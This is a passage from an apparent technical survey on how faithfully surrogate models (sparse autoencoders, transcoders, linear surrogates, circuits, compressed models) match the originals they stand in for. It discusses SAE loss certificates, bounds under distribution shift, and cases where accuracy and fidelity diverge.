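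The double counting also depends on the direction of the disagreement. Suppose the original has a loss of 6 bits on every text. If the SAE raises the loss to 7, the bound without mismatch is 7 + 1 = 8. If the SAE lowers it to 5, the bound is 5 + 1 = 6. The SAE changes the loss by 1 bit in both cases, but the bound is 2 bits above the original's loss in the first case and equal to it in the second. This is reasonable for a limit on the original's loss, but it makes the bound a poor measure of how much the two models disagree.

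Comparing predictions directly is a better way to find the source of the disagreement. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared M with S and then M with G, and the two results were nearly identical at every layer. Almost all of the disagreement therefore came from the reconstruction rather than from leaving out features outside the pool.

### Certified layers that often disagree

Uniform guessing is an easy standard to beat. If mismatch is zero, the limit of the bound stays below 16.97 as long as the gap is under 5.84 bits. An SAE could meet that standard even if the probability it gives the right token is, on geometric average, about 1/57 of the smoothed probability the original model gives it.

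Layer 20 passes with 450,000 samples, but the proxy and the original rank the same token first on only 36.2% of predictions there. The gap of 3.45 bits means that the proxy gives the right token about an eleventh of the smoothed probability that the original gives it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, accuracy falls from 63.4% for the original to 44.1% for the proxy. Layer 30 also passes, but there the two models rank the same token first on about 67% of predictions, and the proxy's HellaSwag accuracy is 58.2%. Reporting only that both layers pass would hide this difference.

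Most of those 450,000 samples are needed for the complexity term. By the formulas above, about 300 samples would be enough for layer 20 if the pool were fixed in advance. The larger number therefore shouldn't increase confidence in the SAE.

The loss gap can also miss disagreements. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the loss over each sequence before taking the absolute difference, so a rise on one token can still cancel a fall on another in the same sequence. Taking the difference token by token would prevent this, but it would compare only the probabilities the models give the correct token. Two models that agree on that probability but spread the rest over different wrong tokens would have no gap.

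### Complexity without readability

The term ln C(m, P) is the log of the number of ways to choose the pool, so it doesn't measure whether a surrogate is simple enough to read, which is usually why people want a simple one. Choosing 372 features to keep can be done in as many ways as choosing 372 to leave out, so a pool of 372 features, which a patient person could read in full, has the same complexity as the pool of 130,700 at layer 30. The term is largest when the pool contains half the dictionary and falls to zero when it contains every feature.

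Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested smaller pools at layer 30 by keeping only the features that appeared a minimum number of times in the calibration text. The conservative bounds use 10,000 samples:

| Minimum appearances | Share of dictionary kept | Mismatch η | Proxy's loss | Conservative bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 6.2064 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 98.9% | 5.5% | 6.2064 | 19.3 |
| 20 | 95.3% | 40.7% | 6.2065 | 33.4 |
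| 50 | 86.5% | 88.5% | 6.2065 | 50.0 |

Removing more than a tenth of the dictionary changed the proxy's loss by only 0.0001 bits, yet the bound rose by 36 bits. Part of the rise comes from the complexity term, which grew because the pool moved further from the full dictionary. The rest comes from the mismatch term Δη, which is 15 bits at 88.5%. Δη is this large because the proof assumes that a single missing feature can do the greatest possible damage, although in practice a rare feature hardly affected the average loss. A developer could avoid this assumption by measuring the difference between S and G on each held-out text, since both models are available.

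The complexity term also exaggerates the contrast between layers. At layer 4 the pool is a little over half the dictionary, so ln C(m, P) is about 90,000, or 35 times its value at layer 30. In GPT-2 Small, too, the bounds are similar across layers until the complexity term is added.

An earlier version of the paper replaced ln C(m, P) with the simpler expression P ln(em/P), which is never smaller and comes to about 131,000 at layer 30. Llama-3-8B needed about 223,000 samples to pass under that version, but it passes with 10,000 under the exact expression, even though the SAE and its predictions are the same.

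### Support mismatch and new kinds of text

"Support mismatch" measures only a narrow form of distribution mismatch, because the calibration text and the evaluation text both come from C4. A low η means the calibration set was large enough to include nearly all the features that other C4 text activates. It doesn't show whether the pool would cover computer code, medical notes or another language.

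C4 was already a different source from the SAE's training text. According to the model card *sae llama 3 8b 32x*, the developers trained the Llama-3-8B SAEs on the RedPajama corpus. If the SAE reconstructs C4 less accurately than its training text, this mismatch increases ε but does not affect η. A developer who saw a large ε might then enlarge the dictionary even though the SAE needed different training text.

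A feature pool can also match when the reconstruction fails. On unfamiliar text, an SAE may use only familiar features but combine them into a vector far from the real activation. Here too, η would be zero and only ε would rise.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested artificial corruption, using the pool from clean text. The bounds stayed below uniform guessing when 15% of the tokens were replaced at random, but not when the text was sequences of random tokens. The certificate thus gives some warning when the evaluation text becomes nonsense, but only if the developer evaluates on the new text.

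### How errors grow over later layers

An early layer might get a poor certificate because its SAE is inaccurate or because the rest of the network amplifies small errors. To separate these explanations, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal passed the real activation and the SAE's reconstruction through the next h layers and measured the KL divergence between the resulting distributions. The divergence mainly reflects the SAE's accuracy when h is 0 or 1, and how later layers affect its error when h is larger.

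In Llama-3-8B, the SAEs at layers 4 and 8 distorted the activations noticeably from the start. The next one or two layers amplified this distortion severely, and the divergence exceeded 11 bits by the end of the network. For SAEs at layers 12 to 20, the divergence started lower but still grew substantially. For those at layers 24 to 30, it started low and grew slightly or not at all. If late layers did better only because fewer layers followed them, all the SAEs would have started at about the same divergence. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that late layers have both better local reconstruction and weaker amplification.

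Comparing divergence across layers needs some caution because an intermediate activation isn't yet a prediction. A divergence of 1 bit at layer 5 may not mean the same thing as 1 bit at layer 29. The growth curves also don't show what causes the amplification.

The first token of each sequence is one possible cause. Its activation is often more than ten times as long as any other token's, and later tokens attend to it when no other token is more useful. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs reconstruct the first position unusually well by normalised error, yet the model's predictions degrade more there than at other positions. A small relative error can still be large in absolute terms. If an activation is 30 times as long as usual, a squared error of 1% is nine times the squared length of an ordinary activation, and attention can carry that error to every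 later token.

Delisle and Tan found that a single direction holds 97% of the activation variance in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, but only 3% once they leave out the first position. In a 32-token sequence, an error at the first token could therefore affect the other 31. GPT-2 is a problem for this explanation because one direction also dominates its middle-layer activations, but its certificates barely vary with depth. A developer could test the idea by keeping the real activation at the first token and measuring the growth again. A possible fix, also from Delisle and Tan, is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards, which reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%.

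A finer analysis would measure the amplification at every layer. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for models whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. It splits the error after each layer into the part that the layer introduced, the part it inherited, and an interaction between them. The "gain" is the size of the inherited error relative to the signal after the layer, divided by its relative size before the layer. A gain of 2 means that the layer doubles this relative error, while any gain below 1 means that the layer shrinks it.

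Ignoring the interaction, suppose three layers each introduce a relative error of 0.01, and the last two have gains of 3 and 2. The error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.04 after two and 0.09 after three. The first layer contributes 0.06 of the final error, the second 0.02 and the third 0.01. The three layers would have equal reconstruction scores, but repairing the first would remove two thirds of the final error. This analysis would suit a replacement model with a transcoder at every layer, where new errors are otherwise hard to separate from inherited ones.

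### Shuffling the features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also checked that the certificate depends on what the SAE has learned and not just on sparsity. They used one random permutation of the dictionary to reassign each active feature's strength to a different feature. This kept the number of active features, their strengths and the size of the pool the same, so the complexity term didn't change either.

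The loss gap rose substantially in all three models. In the earlier version of the paper, which shuffled the features separately for each input, the gap rose by about 6.5 bits for GPT-2 Small, 8.5 for Gemma-2B and 9.5 for Llama-3-8B. The certificate can therefore detect a badly broken dictionary, but only through the loss gap.

The shuffling test is easy to pass because shuffling destroys the reconstruction completely. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that a dictionary with no interpretable features could be just as sensitive to shuffling. The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues would be a harder test, since they reconstruct activations almost as well as fully trained ones. Their loss gaps might be small enough for a good certificate.

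### Why accept a looser bound?

To calculate ε, the developer has to run the original model on every held-out text, so its loss on those texts is already known. Applying the same sampling formula directly to that loss gives a bound of 5.29 + 0.21 = 5.50 bits with 10,000 samples. The SAE certificate gives 7.92 bits at the best layer, so it is a weaker guarantee about the original model than this simpler calculation on the same data.

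Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal value the certificate because it shows whether a particular SAE preserves enough of the model's predictions and which term prevents a good bound. A direct bound can't show this because it is the same for every SAE. They describe the certificate as a criterion for using an SAE as a "cautious interpretive lens" on one distribution of text and say that it isn't a complete measure of explanation quality. Those limits are appropriate and exclude any claim about mechanism, because every term except the feature pool depends only on outputs.

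A looser bound can take far less computation to prove. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) studies small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves an average accuracy of 99.92%, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that uses an understanding of the model's parts guarantees 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer. For proofs that use even fewer operations, the guaranteed accuracy is 70% or lower.

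Gross and colleagues found some evidence that a more faithful understanding of the model gives a tighter bound for a proof of a given length. But wherever they could not explain part of the model, the proof had to assume that this part did the greatest possible harm, as with the mismatch term. These assumptions compound across components, and they made some bounds useless even though the unexplained parts had little effect in practice. The SAE certificate avoids most of these assumptions by measuring the final loss, but it doesn't save computation, because it still runs the original model instead of using a shorter argument.

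### Choosing a layer and a calibration set

The certificate is most useful for choosing where to insert an SAE. For Llama-3-8B, it ranks layer 30 best, as do top-1 agreement and KL divergence. But the loss gap alone ranks the eight layers in the same order, so a developer who only needs to choose a layer can skip the rest of the calculation.

Unlike the loss gap, the mismatch term provides a way to decide how much calibration text is enough. In the calibration experiment, η fell from 0.2466 to 0.0029 as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal added data. Its contribution to the bound fell from 4.18 to 0.05 bits, so collecting more C4 text could improve the bound by at most another 0.05 bits. Even if an auditor examined every feature in the pool, about one input in four would use a feature they had never seen when η is 0.2466, compared with about one in 345 when it is 0.0029.

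More calibration text could change the result for layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Its proxy loss and loss gap add up to 16.17 bits, and the mismatch of 5.2% pushes the total just above the limit of 16.97. Lowering the mismatch to 4% would bring the total down to 16.85, and with enough samples the layer would pass. The proxy's loss would still be about 10.7 bits, twice the original's.

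## Does agreement on familiar inputs carry over to new ones?

A fidelity score describes only the inputs a developer tested, and people often use surrogates on other inputs. A distilled student has to continue its own text instead of its teacher's, and LIME's samples can lie far from the input the user wants explained. An auditor may use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on web pages to study how a model reads medical notes. In such cases, the gap between the surrogate's behavior and the original's can grow sharply even though neither model has changed.

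### How a small average hides a large error

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the original on half of the loan applicants who have no credit history and on 1% of everyone else. If applicants without a credit history make up 1% of the test inputs, the average gap is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.015

If they make up half of the inputs after deployment, it is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.255

The gap is now 17 times as large. A bigger test set from the same source would not reveal the problem, because it would only estimate the 0.015 more precisely. Reporting the gap separately for applicants without a credit history would reveal it, but only if the developer thought to check that group. In a test of 1,000 applicants, the group contributes about ten people and five of the 15 disagreements, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

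### Bounds on the gap after a shift

Under the density-ratio bound, if no input is more than C times as common in deployment as in testing, the gap in deployment is at most C times the gap in testing. Applicants without a credit history become 50 times as common, so the bound is 50 × 0.0149 = 0.745, almost three times the true gap. The bound is loose because it allows for every disagreement to become 50 times as common, although two thirds of them involve applicants with a credit history.

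A developer who knows the ratio for each test input can instead weight each disagreement by it. Disagreements about applicants without a credit history then get a weight of 50 and the others a weight of about 0.5, which gives exactly 0.255. But with 1,000 test inputs, this estimate depends mostly on five disagreements, each adding 0.05.

The density-ratio bound fails when deployment includes inputs that never occurred in testing, because C is then infinite. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a version that still works with a few such inputs. They define ρ as the lowest ratio of training probability to deployment probability among all sets of inputs with a deployment probability of at least ε. A surrogate with a deployment gap of ε or more must have a training gap of at least ρε, so about 1/ρ times the usual number of samples is enough to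 rule it out. In the loan example, ρ is 1/50. Their theorem assumes that the learned model matches every training sample, which a simplified surrogate rarely does. They also point out that ρ can be zero in most of the cases people care about, and the theorem then provides no guarantee.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid the ratio. They take a class H of classifiers and ask how much the disagreement between any two members can change between the old inputs and the new ones. Half of their divergence d is the largest such change. If the original supplies the labels, their bound for a surrogate g in H is

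gap_new(g) ≤ gap_old(g) + ½d + λ

where λ is the smallest total gap, old plus new, that any single member of H can achieve. The proof uses the triangle inequality, with that best member as the intermediate model. If H contains the original, λ is zero. If H contains only linear models and the original is not linear, λ is a form of approximation error, and better training data can't remove it.

In the loan example, the share of applicants without a credit history rises by 0.49, so the disagreement between any two classifiers can change by at most 0.49. With λ at zero, the bound is 0.0149 + 0.49, or about 0.505. This is tighter than 0.745 but still twice the true gap.

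Unlike the density-ratio bound, this bound stays finite when the new inputs never occurred before, but it can still be useless. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel is always red, then tested on photographs in which it is yellow. If H includes a classifier that swaps its answers when the pixel is yellow, that classifier agrees with a normal one on every old photograph and disagrees on every new one. The divergence is then as large as possible, and the bound allows a gap of 100%, although nobody expects one pixel to have that effect on a real classifier.

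The divergence is also hard to compute. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, note that finding the best classifier among neural networks is intractable. A weaker classifier underestimates the divergence, so the resulting upper bound on error may not hold. They calculated four bounds that are more practical, for networks that classify digits and X-rays. All four exceeded 100% error until the researchers used part of the training data to tighten them. The tightest bound they could then estimate was based on density ratios.

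### Free labels, and which inputs to collect

Breitholtz and Johansson study developers who have no true labels for the new inputs. The developer of a surrogate can get labels from the original, which will label any input. Breitholtz and Johansson also have to assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same after the shift to new inputs, an assumption nobody can verify statistically. For a surrogate, it holds as long as the original does not change.

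The developer can therefore measure the gap directly. Running both models on 1,000 inputs from deployment gives the rate of disagreement to within about 0.043 with 95% confidence, so a developer who has those inputs doesn't need a bound of 0.505.

Knowing which inputs to collect is difficult. Last month's loan applications may not resemble next year's, and an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour may have no prompt that triggers it.

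Aaronson and colleagues prove that agreement carries over to new inputs if the features that either model uses have the same distribution as in the old inputs, even if all other features differ completely. The condition has to cover the features of both models. For example, suppose the original outputs x₁ and the surrogate outputs x₁ XOR x₂. If x₂ is always 0 in the training inputs, the models agree on all of them, but they disagree on any new input where x₂ is 1. Someone reading a LIME explanation can see which features the surrogate uses, but usually wants the explanation because nobody knows which features the original uses.

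### Simplified Transformers on brackets and code

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested surrogates on inputs chosen to be unfamiliar. The original models were small Transformers trained on sequences of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They had to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. They were perfect on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, almost perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

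Each surrogate simplified the model's second attention layer, which finds a bracket's partner by comparing vectors called queries and keys. One surrogate kept only the directions in which these vectors varied most. Another replaced each vector with the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres. The researchers used 1,000 training sequences to find the directions and the centres.

With only four directions, the first surrogate matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the surrogate's predictions differed considerably from it. A researcher who studied only the surrogate would have underestimated how well the original generalises. The simplified vectors still contained coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the original needed for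 unfamiliar sequences.

A third surrogate, which used no data, gave all of the attention to the highest-scoring key. It matched the original well on new arrangements, but on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, which made the original appear to generalise better than it does. A surrogate that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore not match it on another.

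Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a simplified attention head that helps to copy words from earlier in the text, where agreement on repeated words was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible drop, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket. These figures cover only characters that the original predicted correctly, so every disagreement is an error by the surrogate, and the comparison couldn't have revealed a surrogate that generalises better than its original.

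The researchers suggest two explanations. The 1,000 sequences may have lacked the right examples, in which case refitting the surrogate on more deeply nested sequences should help. Or some features may matter for generalisation but vary little, so a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation would drop them even with the right examples. In that case, the surrogate would need more directions, or a training loss that measures the effect on the output.

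### Predicting behaviour from a model's internals

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how models would treat new inputs by examining them only on familiar ones. They trained 270 small Transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires correct nesting. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

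The new strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting, as in ")(", so the two rules gave opposite answers. One group of networks labelled nearly all of these strings true, while another labelled most of them false. If a network from the first group served as a surrogate for one that followed the nesting rule, the gap between them would be at most 2% on familiar strings and close to 100% on the new ones.

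The researchers then examined attention on the familiar strings and found that some networks had an attention head that distinguished the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones up to that point. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. A similar method worked for 79 networks that turn English statements into questions.

These heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of nesting head became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, but networks with another type became better. Heads of the second type were a sign that a network followed the nesting rule, even though they interfered with it.

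In the same experiment, spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A component that seems unnecessary when removed on familiar inputs may therefore be essential on others, possibly because backup circuits replace it only on familiar inputs. Causal tests can still be useful for prediction. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which features that caused a model's behaviour on familiar data predicted its errors on new data better than features that didn't cause it.

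The prediction relied on hundreds of networks that the researchers could test on the new strings. A developer with one language model has no such collection and may not know the candidate rules. But when there are two plausible rules, the experiment shows the value of collecting inputs for which the rules give different outputs.

### How small a shift exposes a surrogate?

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that changing the mix of familiar inputs can expose an explanation's hidden errors. The theorem compares a model built from the explanation with a ground-truth model, and makes three assumptions:

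- The loss on any input lies between 0 and B.
- On the familiar distribution P, the two models' average losses differ by at most ε₀.
- In some region A, the explanation model's loss is higher than the other model's by at least δ on average.

The proof adds more inputs from A:

P_new = (1 − λ)P + λP(·|A)

The explanation model's excess loss is at least δ on the added inputs and at least −ε₀ on the rest. If the added inputs make up a fraction λ of the mixture, its excess loss on the whole mixture is at least λδ − ε₀. Setting λ to (Δ + ε₀)/δ guarantees an excess of at least Δ.

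Li measures loss against the truth. If we measure disagreement with the original model instead, the theorem applies to the loan example, with δ = 0.5 and ε₀ = 0.0149. Raising the share of applicants without a credit history from 1% to 50% requires λ = 0.495. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least 0.233 for this shift, close to the actual 0.255. But replacing half of the inputs is a large shift. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.05 requires λ = 0.13.

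The theorem shows only that the shift changes the ground-truth model's loss by at most λB, although Li describes that model as unchanged. Because δ can't exceed B, this limit is always larger than the guaranteed excess Δ. If A is difficult for both models, both can perform much worse after the shift.

The theorem also requires region A to exist. A surrogate that never does worse than its original against the true labels has no such region. When the measure is disagreement, A is the set of inputs on which the two models differ, so every imperfect surrogate has such a region. The theorem therefore applies to a surrogate that differs from its original on one input in a million as well as to a terrible one. It doesn't show how to find A without comparing the models, or whether real use will ever concentrate there. It also covers only reweightings of inputs that already occur in P, not an entirely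 new kind of input.

None of Li's eight robustness checks includes such a worst case. They test Li's method, which combines many explanations written by a language model, on predicting clicks in a live-streaming app. Accuracy fell only slightly under ordinary shifts, from 0.771 to 0.767 on later data and to 0.753 for users with no history. However, these figures measure accuracy against real clicks, not fidelity to another model. Li acknowledges that the theorem might also apply to the combined explanation, since it is itself a single explanation, but replies that the region where it errs should shrink as the method combines more explanations.

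### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar text

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages, mostly in English, and tested it on other text. They then trained a small second SAE for each kind of text to reconstruct what the first one missed. Converted to fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), their results include:

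| Text | First SAE alone | With the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 28.1% | – |
| UN debates | 30.7% | 22.6% |
| Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% |
| Russian | 54.5% | 27.5% |
| Japanese | 65.2% | 30.5% |

The FVU was 26.4 points higher on Russian than on the web pages, and adding the second SAE lowered the Russian FVU by 27.0 points. Distribution mismatch seems to pass the repair test, but the second SAE also added 1,024 features, so the repair changed the surrogate's complexity as well as its training data. In another experiment, retraining the first SAE on Russian without adding features lowered its FVU there to 17.1%. The dictionary was therefore large enough for Russian, and the problem was its training text. Retraining also raised the FVU on the web pages to 48.3%, whereas adding a second SAE left it almost unchanged.

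A text's topic doesn't reliably show how unfamiliar the text is to an SAE. A public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 32.8% on the same web pages and 34.3% on Russian, but 44.9% on chemistry. The change in FVU also doesn't show how much the language model's predictions improve. For Qwen, the second SAE lowered the language model's loss by 2.66 on Russian but only 0.17 on chemistry, even though FVU improved less than twice as much on Russian as on chemistry.

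A developer who knows the intended use can train on that kind of text from the start. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size. However, in a test on words with several meanings, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that training on data from the test's own domain gave higher precision but lower recall than training on general text.

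Even if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs new text accurately, that doesn't show that its features keep their meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Features that worked well on one dataset varied greatly on others, and the usual way of choosing them could fail even when the dictionary contained one that generalised. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result. SAE features classified unfamiliar images more accurately than the original model's own representations, although this measures accuracy rather than fidelity to the original model.

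There is less evidence about transcoders. Mao and colleagues tested their replacement models on the specialised agent-memory prompts they wanted to explain, using 50 prompts for each stage of the task. Measuring the same transcoders' fidelity in the same way on ordinary text would show whether the switch to specialised prompts affected it.

An SAE's difficulties can also help a developer find unfamiliar inputs. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model and its SAEs on simple stories without typos, then added typos. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active in one layer. They combine this effect with reconstruction error in a score for each activation x:

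F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, s is the median squared error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature was active in training. A feature active 1% of the time adds 4.6 per unit of strength, while one active half the time adds nothing.

Suresh and colleagues used the score to choose text for further training of the language model. Training on text above the 70th percentile led to a final loss more than 3% lower than training on text from the lowest tenth. A surrogate's developer could also use the score to decide which inputs to run through both models first. But a high score shows only that an input is unusual for the SAE, and the two models may still agree on it. They may also disagree on an input with a low score, if later layers amplify a small error. The score can rank only inputs the developer has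 already collected.

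## Should accuracy on the task count as fidelity?

Developers often test a surrogate against the correct answers instead of the original, because benchmarks supply those answers and most users care about accuracy. But a surrogate can become more accurate while matching the original less closely, as some distilled students do.

### Splitting the surrogate's error

Let y be the true answer, f the original's output and g the surrogate's. The surrogate's error is the original's error plus the surrogate's departure from the original:

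g − y = (f − y) + (g − f)

Squaring both sides and averaging over inputs gives

E(g − y)² = E(f − y)² + E(g − f)² + 2E[(f − y)(g − f)]

The left side is the surrogate's task risk, and the right side is the sum of the original's task risk, the fidelity gap and a cross term. The cross term is positive when the surrogate's departures from the original add to the original's errors and negative when they offset them. Suppose the true answer is 10 and the original outputs 12. Surrogates that output 13 and 11 both have a fidelity gap of 1, but their squared errors are 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 and 4 + 1 − 4 = 1.

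The surrogate is more accurate than the original whenever the cross term is negative and larger in magnitude than the fidelity gap. Whether that happens depends on the truth, which isn't used to compute fidelity. Suppose the original's output is a wavy curve, the surrogate is the straight line that fits it best, and the mean squared distance between them is 0.04. If the truth is the straight line, the surrogate has no error and the original has a mean squared error of 0.04. If the truth is the wavy curve, the errors are reversed, but the fidelity gap is still 0.04.

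Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of the first case. They study a strong student that learns from a weaker teacher's answers, as when researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2 and it outperformed GPT-2. Their theorem assumes that the student is the closest match to the teacher in its class, that the class contains the truth, and that averaging any two members of the class gives another member. Then

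E(g − y)² ≤ E(f − y)² − E(g − f)²

so the student beats its teacher by at least the fidelity gap. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend this kind of result to classification.

In experiments on artificial data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the student's gain almost exactly equaled the gap. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles on the artificial data, so that the weaker model learned from the stronger one, the student got worse by almost exactly the gap. The weaker model isn't always the smaller one. When the models had little data for their initial training, the simpler network learned the better representation. A developer therefore can't assume that a small surrogate's departures from the original are harmful or that a large one's are improvements.

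A small fidelity gap limits the difference in accuracy, because the root-mean-square errors of the two models can't differ by more than the root-mean-square distance between their predictions. But similar accuracy puts only a loose limit on the gap. If one model's predictions are always 2 too high and the other's are always 2 too low, the models have the same root-mean-square error, but their predictions are 4 apart.

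### A surrogate that beats its network on expensive homes

Eshbaugh measures fidelity with a "linearity score", the R-squared between a network's predictions and those of the linear model that fits them best. A low score means no linear surrogate can match the network closely, so it indicates approximation error.

A network trained on y = x·sin(x) with a little noise, for x between −4 and 4, reached an R-squared of 0.98 against the truth. The linearity score and the surrogate's R-squared against the truth were both about −0.01. The curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line is flat and captures none of the curve's variation.

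The insurance experiment from the first section is harder to interpret. On a scale where the variance of the real costs is 1, the network's error was 0.13 and the linear surrogate's was 0.33. If the network's predictions vary about as much as the costs, the fidelity gap was about 0.08, which leaves a cross term of about 0.12. The surrogate's departures from the network therefore tended to add to the network's errors. Without the cross term, the surrogate's error would have been 0.21, about the same as the 0.22 of a linear model trained on the real costs.

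That cross term is suspiciously large. If both linear models were the best possible on the test inputs, the difference between their errors (0.11) would be the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. That would be most of the network's total error of 0.13, which seems unlikely for a trained network. Some of the surrogate's poor result may come from an imperfect fit or from chance variation in the test data.

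For California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution and also tested them on the lowest and highest tenths:

| Income range | Fidelity (R-squared) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest tenth | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest tenth | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors. Fidelity was almost the same in the middle and highest ranges, yet the surrogate was much less accurate than the network in the middle range and more accurate in the highest. For the highest tenth, the mean squared error was 0.859 for the network and 0.707 for the surrogate, so the cross term must have been negative and about 0.15 larger in size than the fidelity gap. A developer who judged surrogates by accuracy on these homes would prefer the linear model, although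 it was no closer to the network there than on middle-income homes.

Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity in the lowest tenth to the network's nonlinear behaviour there. R-squared also falls when the network's predictions vary less, so the drop from 0.65 to 0.289 doesn't prove that the two models' predicted prices were further apart.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

A surrogate can be as accurate as the original model without making the same mistakes. On a yes-or-no task, two classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If both are 90% accurate, they never disagree when they make the same mistakes, disagree on 18% of inputs when their mistakes are independent, and disagree on 20% when their mistakes never overlap.

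Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found large differences of this kind in language models compressed by storing numbers at lower precision. Across six compression schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the count by 20–40% on multiple-choice tasks.

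The changes nearly cancel because wrong answers are less stable. A model's first choice usually has a large lead over its second when it answers correctly, but the lead is smaller when it is wrong, so a small disturbance can reverse it. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the original's correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed on a broad knowledge test. Suppose the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At those rates, 30 right answers and about 53 wrong ones change. If 30 of the 53 become right, accuracy stays at 60%, although about 83 answers are different.

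Two surrogates can also score the same on fidelity but differ in accuracy. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B. On mathematics problems, both versions had the same KL divergence from the original and changed its top token about equally often, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Neither fidelity measure shows how the changes affect accuracy.

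### Do circuits reproduce mistakes?

A surrogate that is always right agrees with a 90% accurate original on 90% of inputs but reproduces none of its mistakes. A high overall agreement rate can therefore hide the surrogate's failure to reproduce the errors an auditor wants to study.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) looks for this problem in circuits, which are small sets of a model's own components that researchers believe perform a task. To test a circuit, researchers replace the outputs of all other components, for example with their averages over similar prompts. The result is a surrogate built from parts of the original. The main task uses sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which should be completed with "Sara". GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

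With averages as replacements, four circuits matched GPT-2's answer on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts GPT-2 got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The best-known circuit, which researchers assembled by hand from 26 attention heads, reproduced 15.2% of GPT-2's errors. Its overall agreement with GPT-2 was still about 98.8%, because GPT-2 makes so few errors on this task. The circuit scored 0.956 out of 1 on a standard faithfulness measure based on the average preference for the right name.

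Researchers selected three of the four GPT-2 circuits to match the model's full output distribution, with no reward for correct answers, so training for accuracy doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce correct answers more reliably than errors. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain it either. On a set of hard science questions, 38.4% of the examples used to find a circuit in Gemma 2 2B were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the errors.

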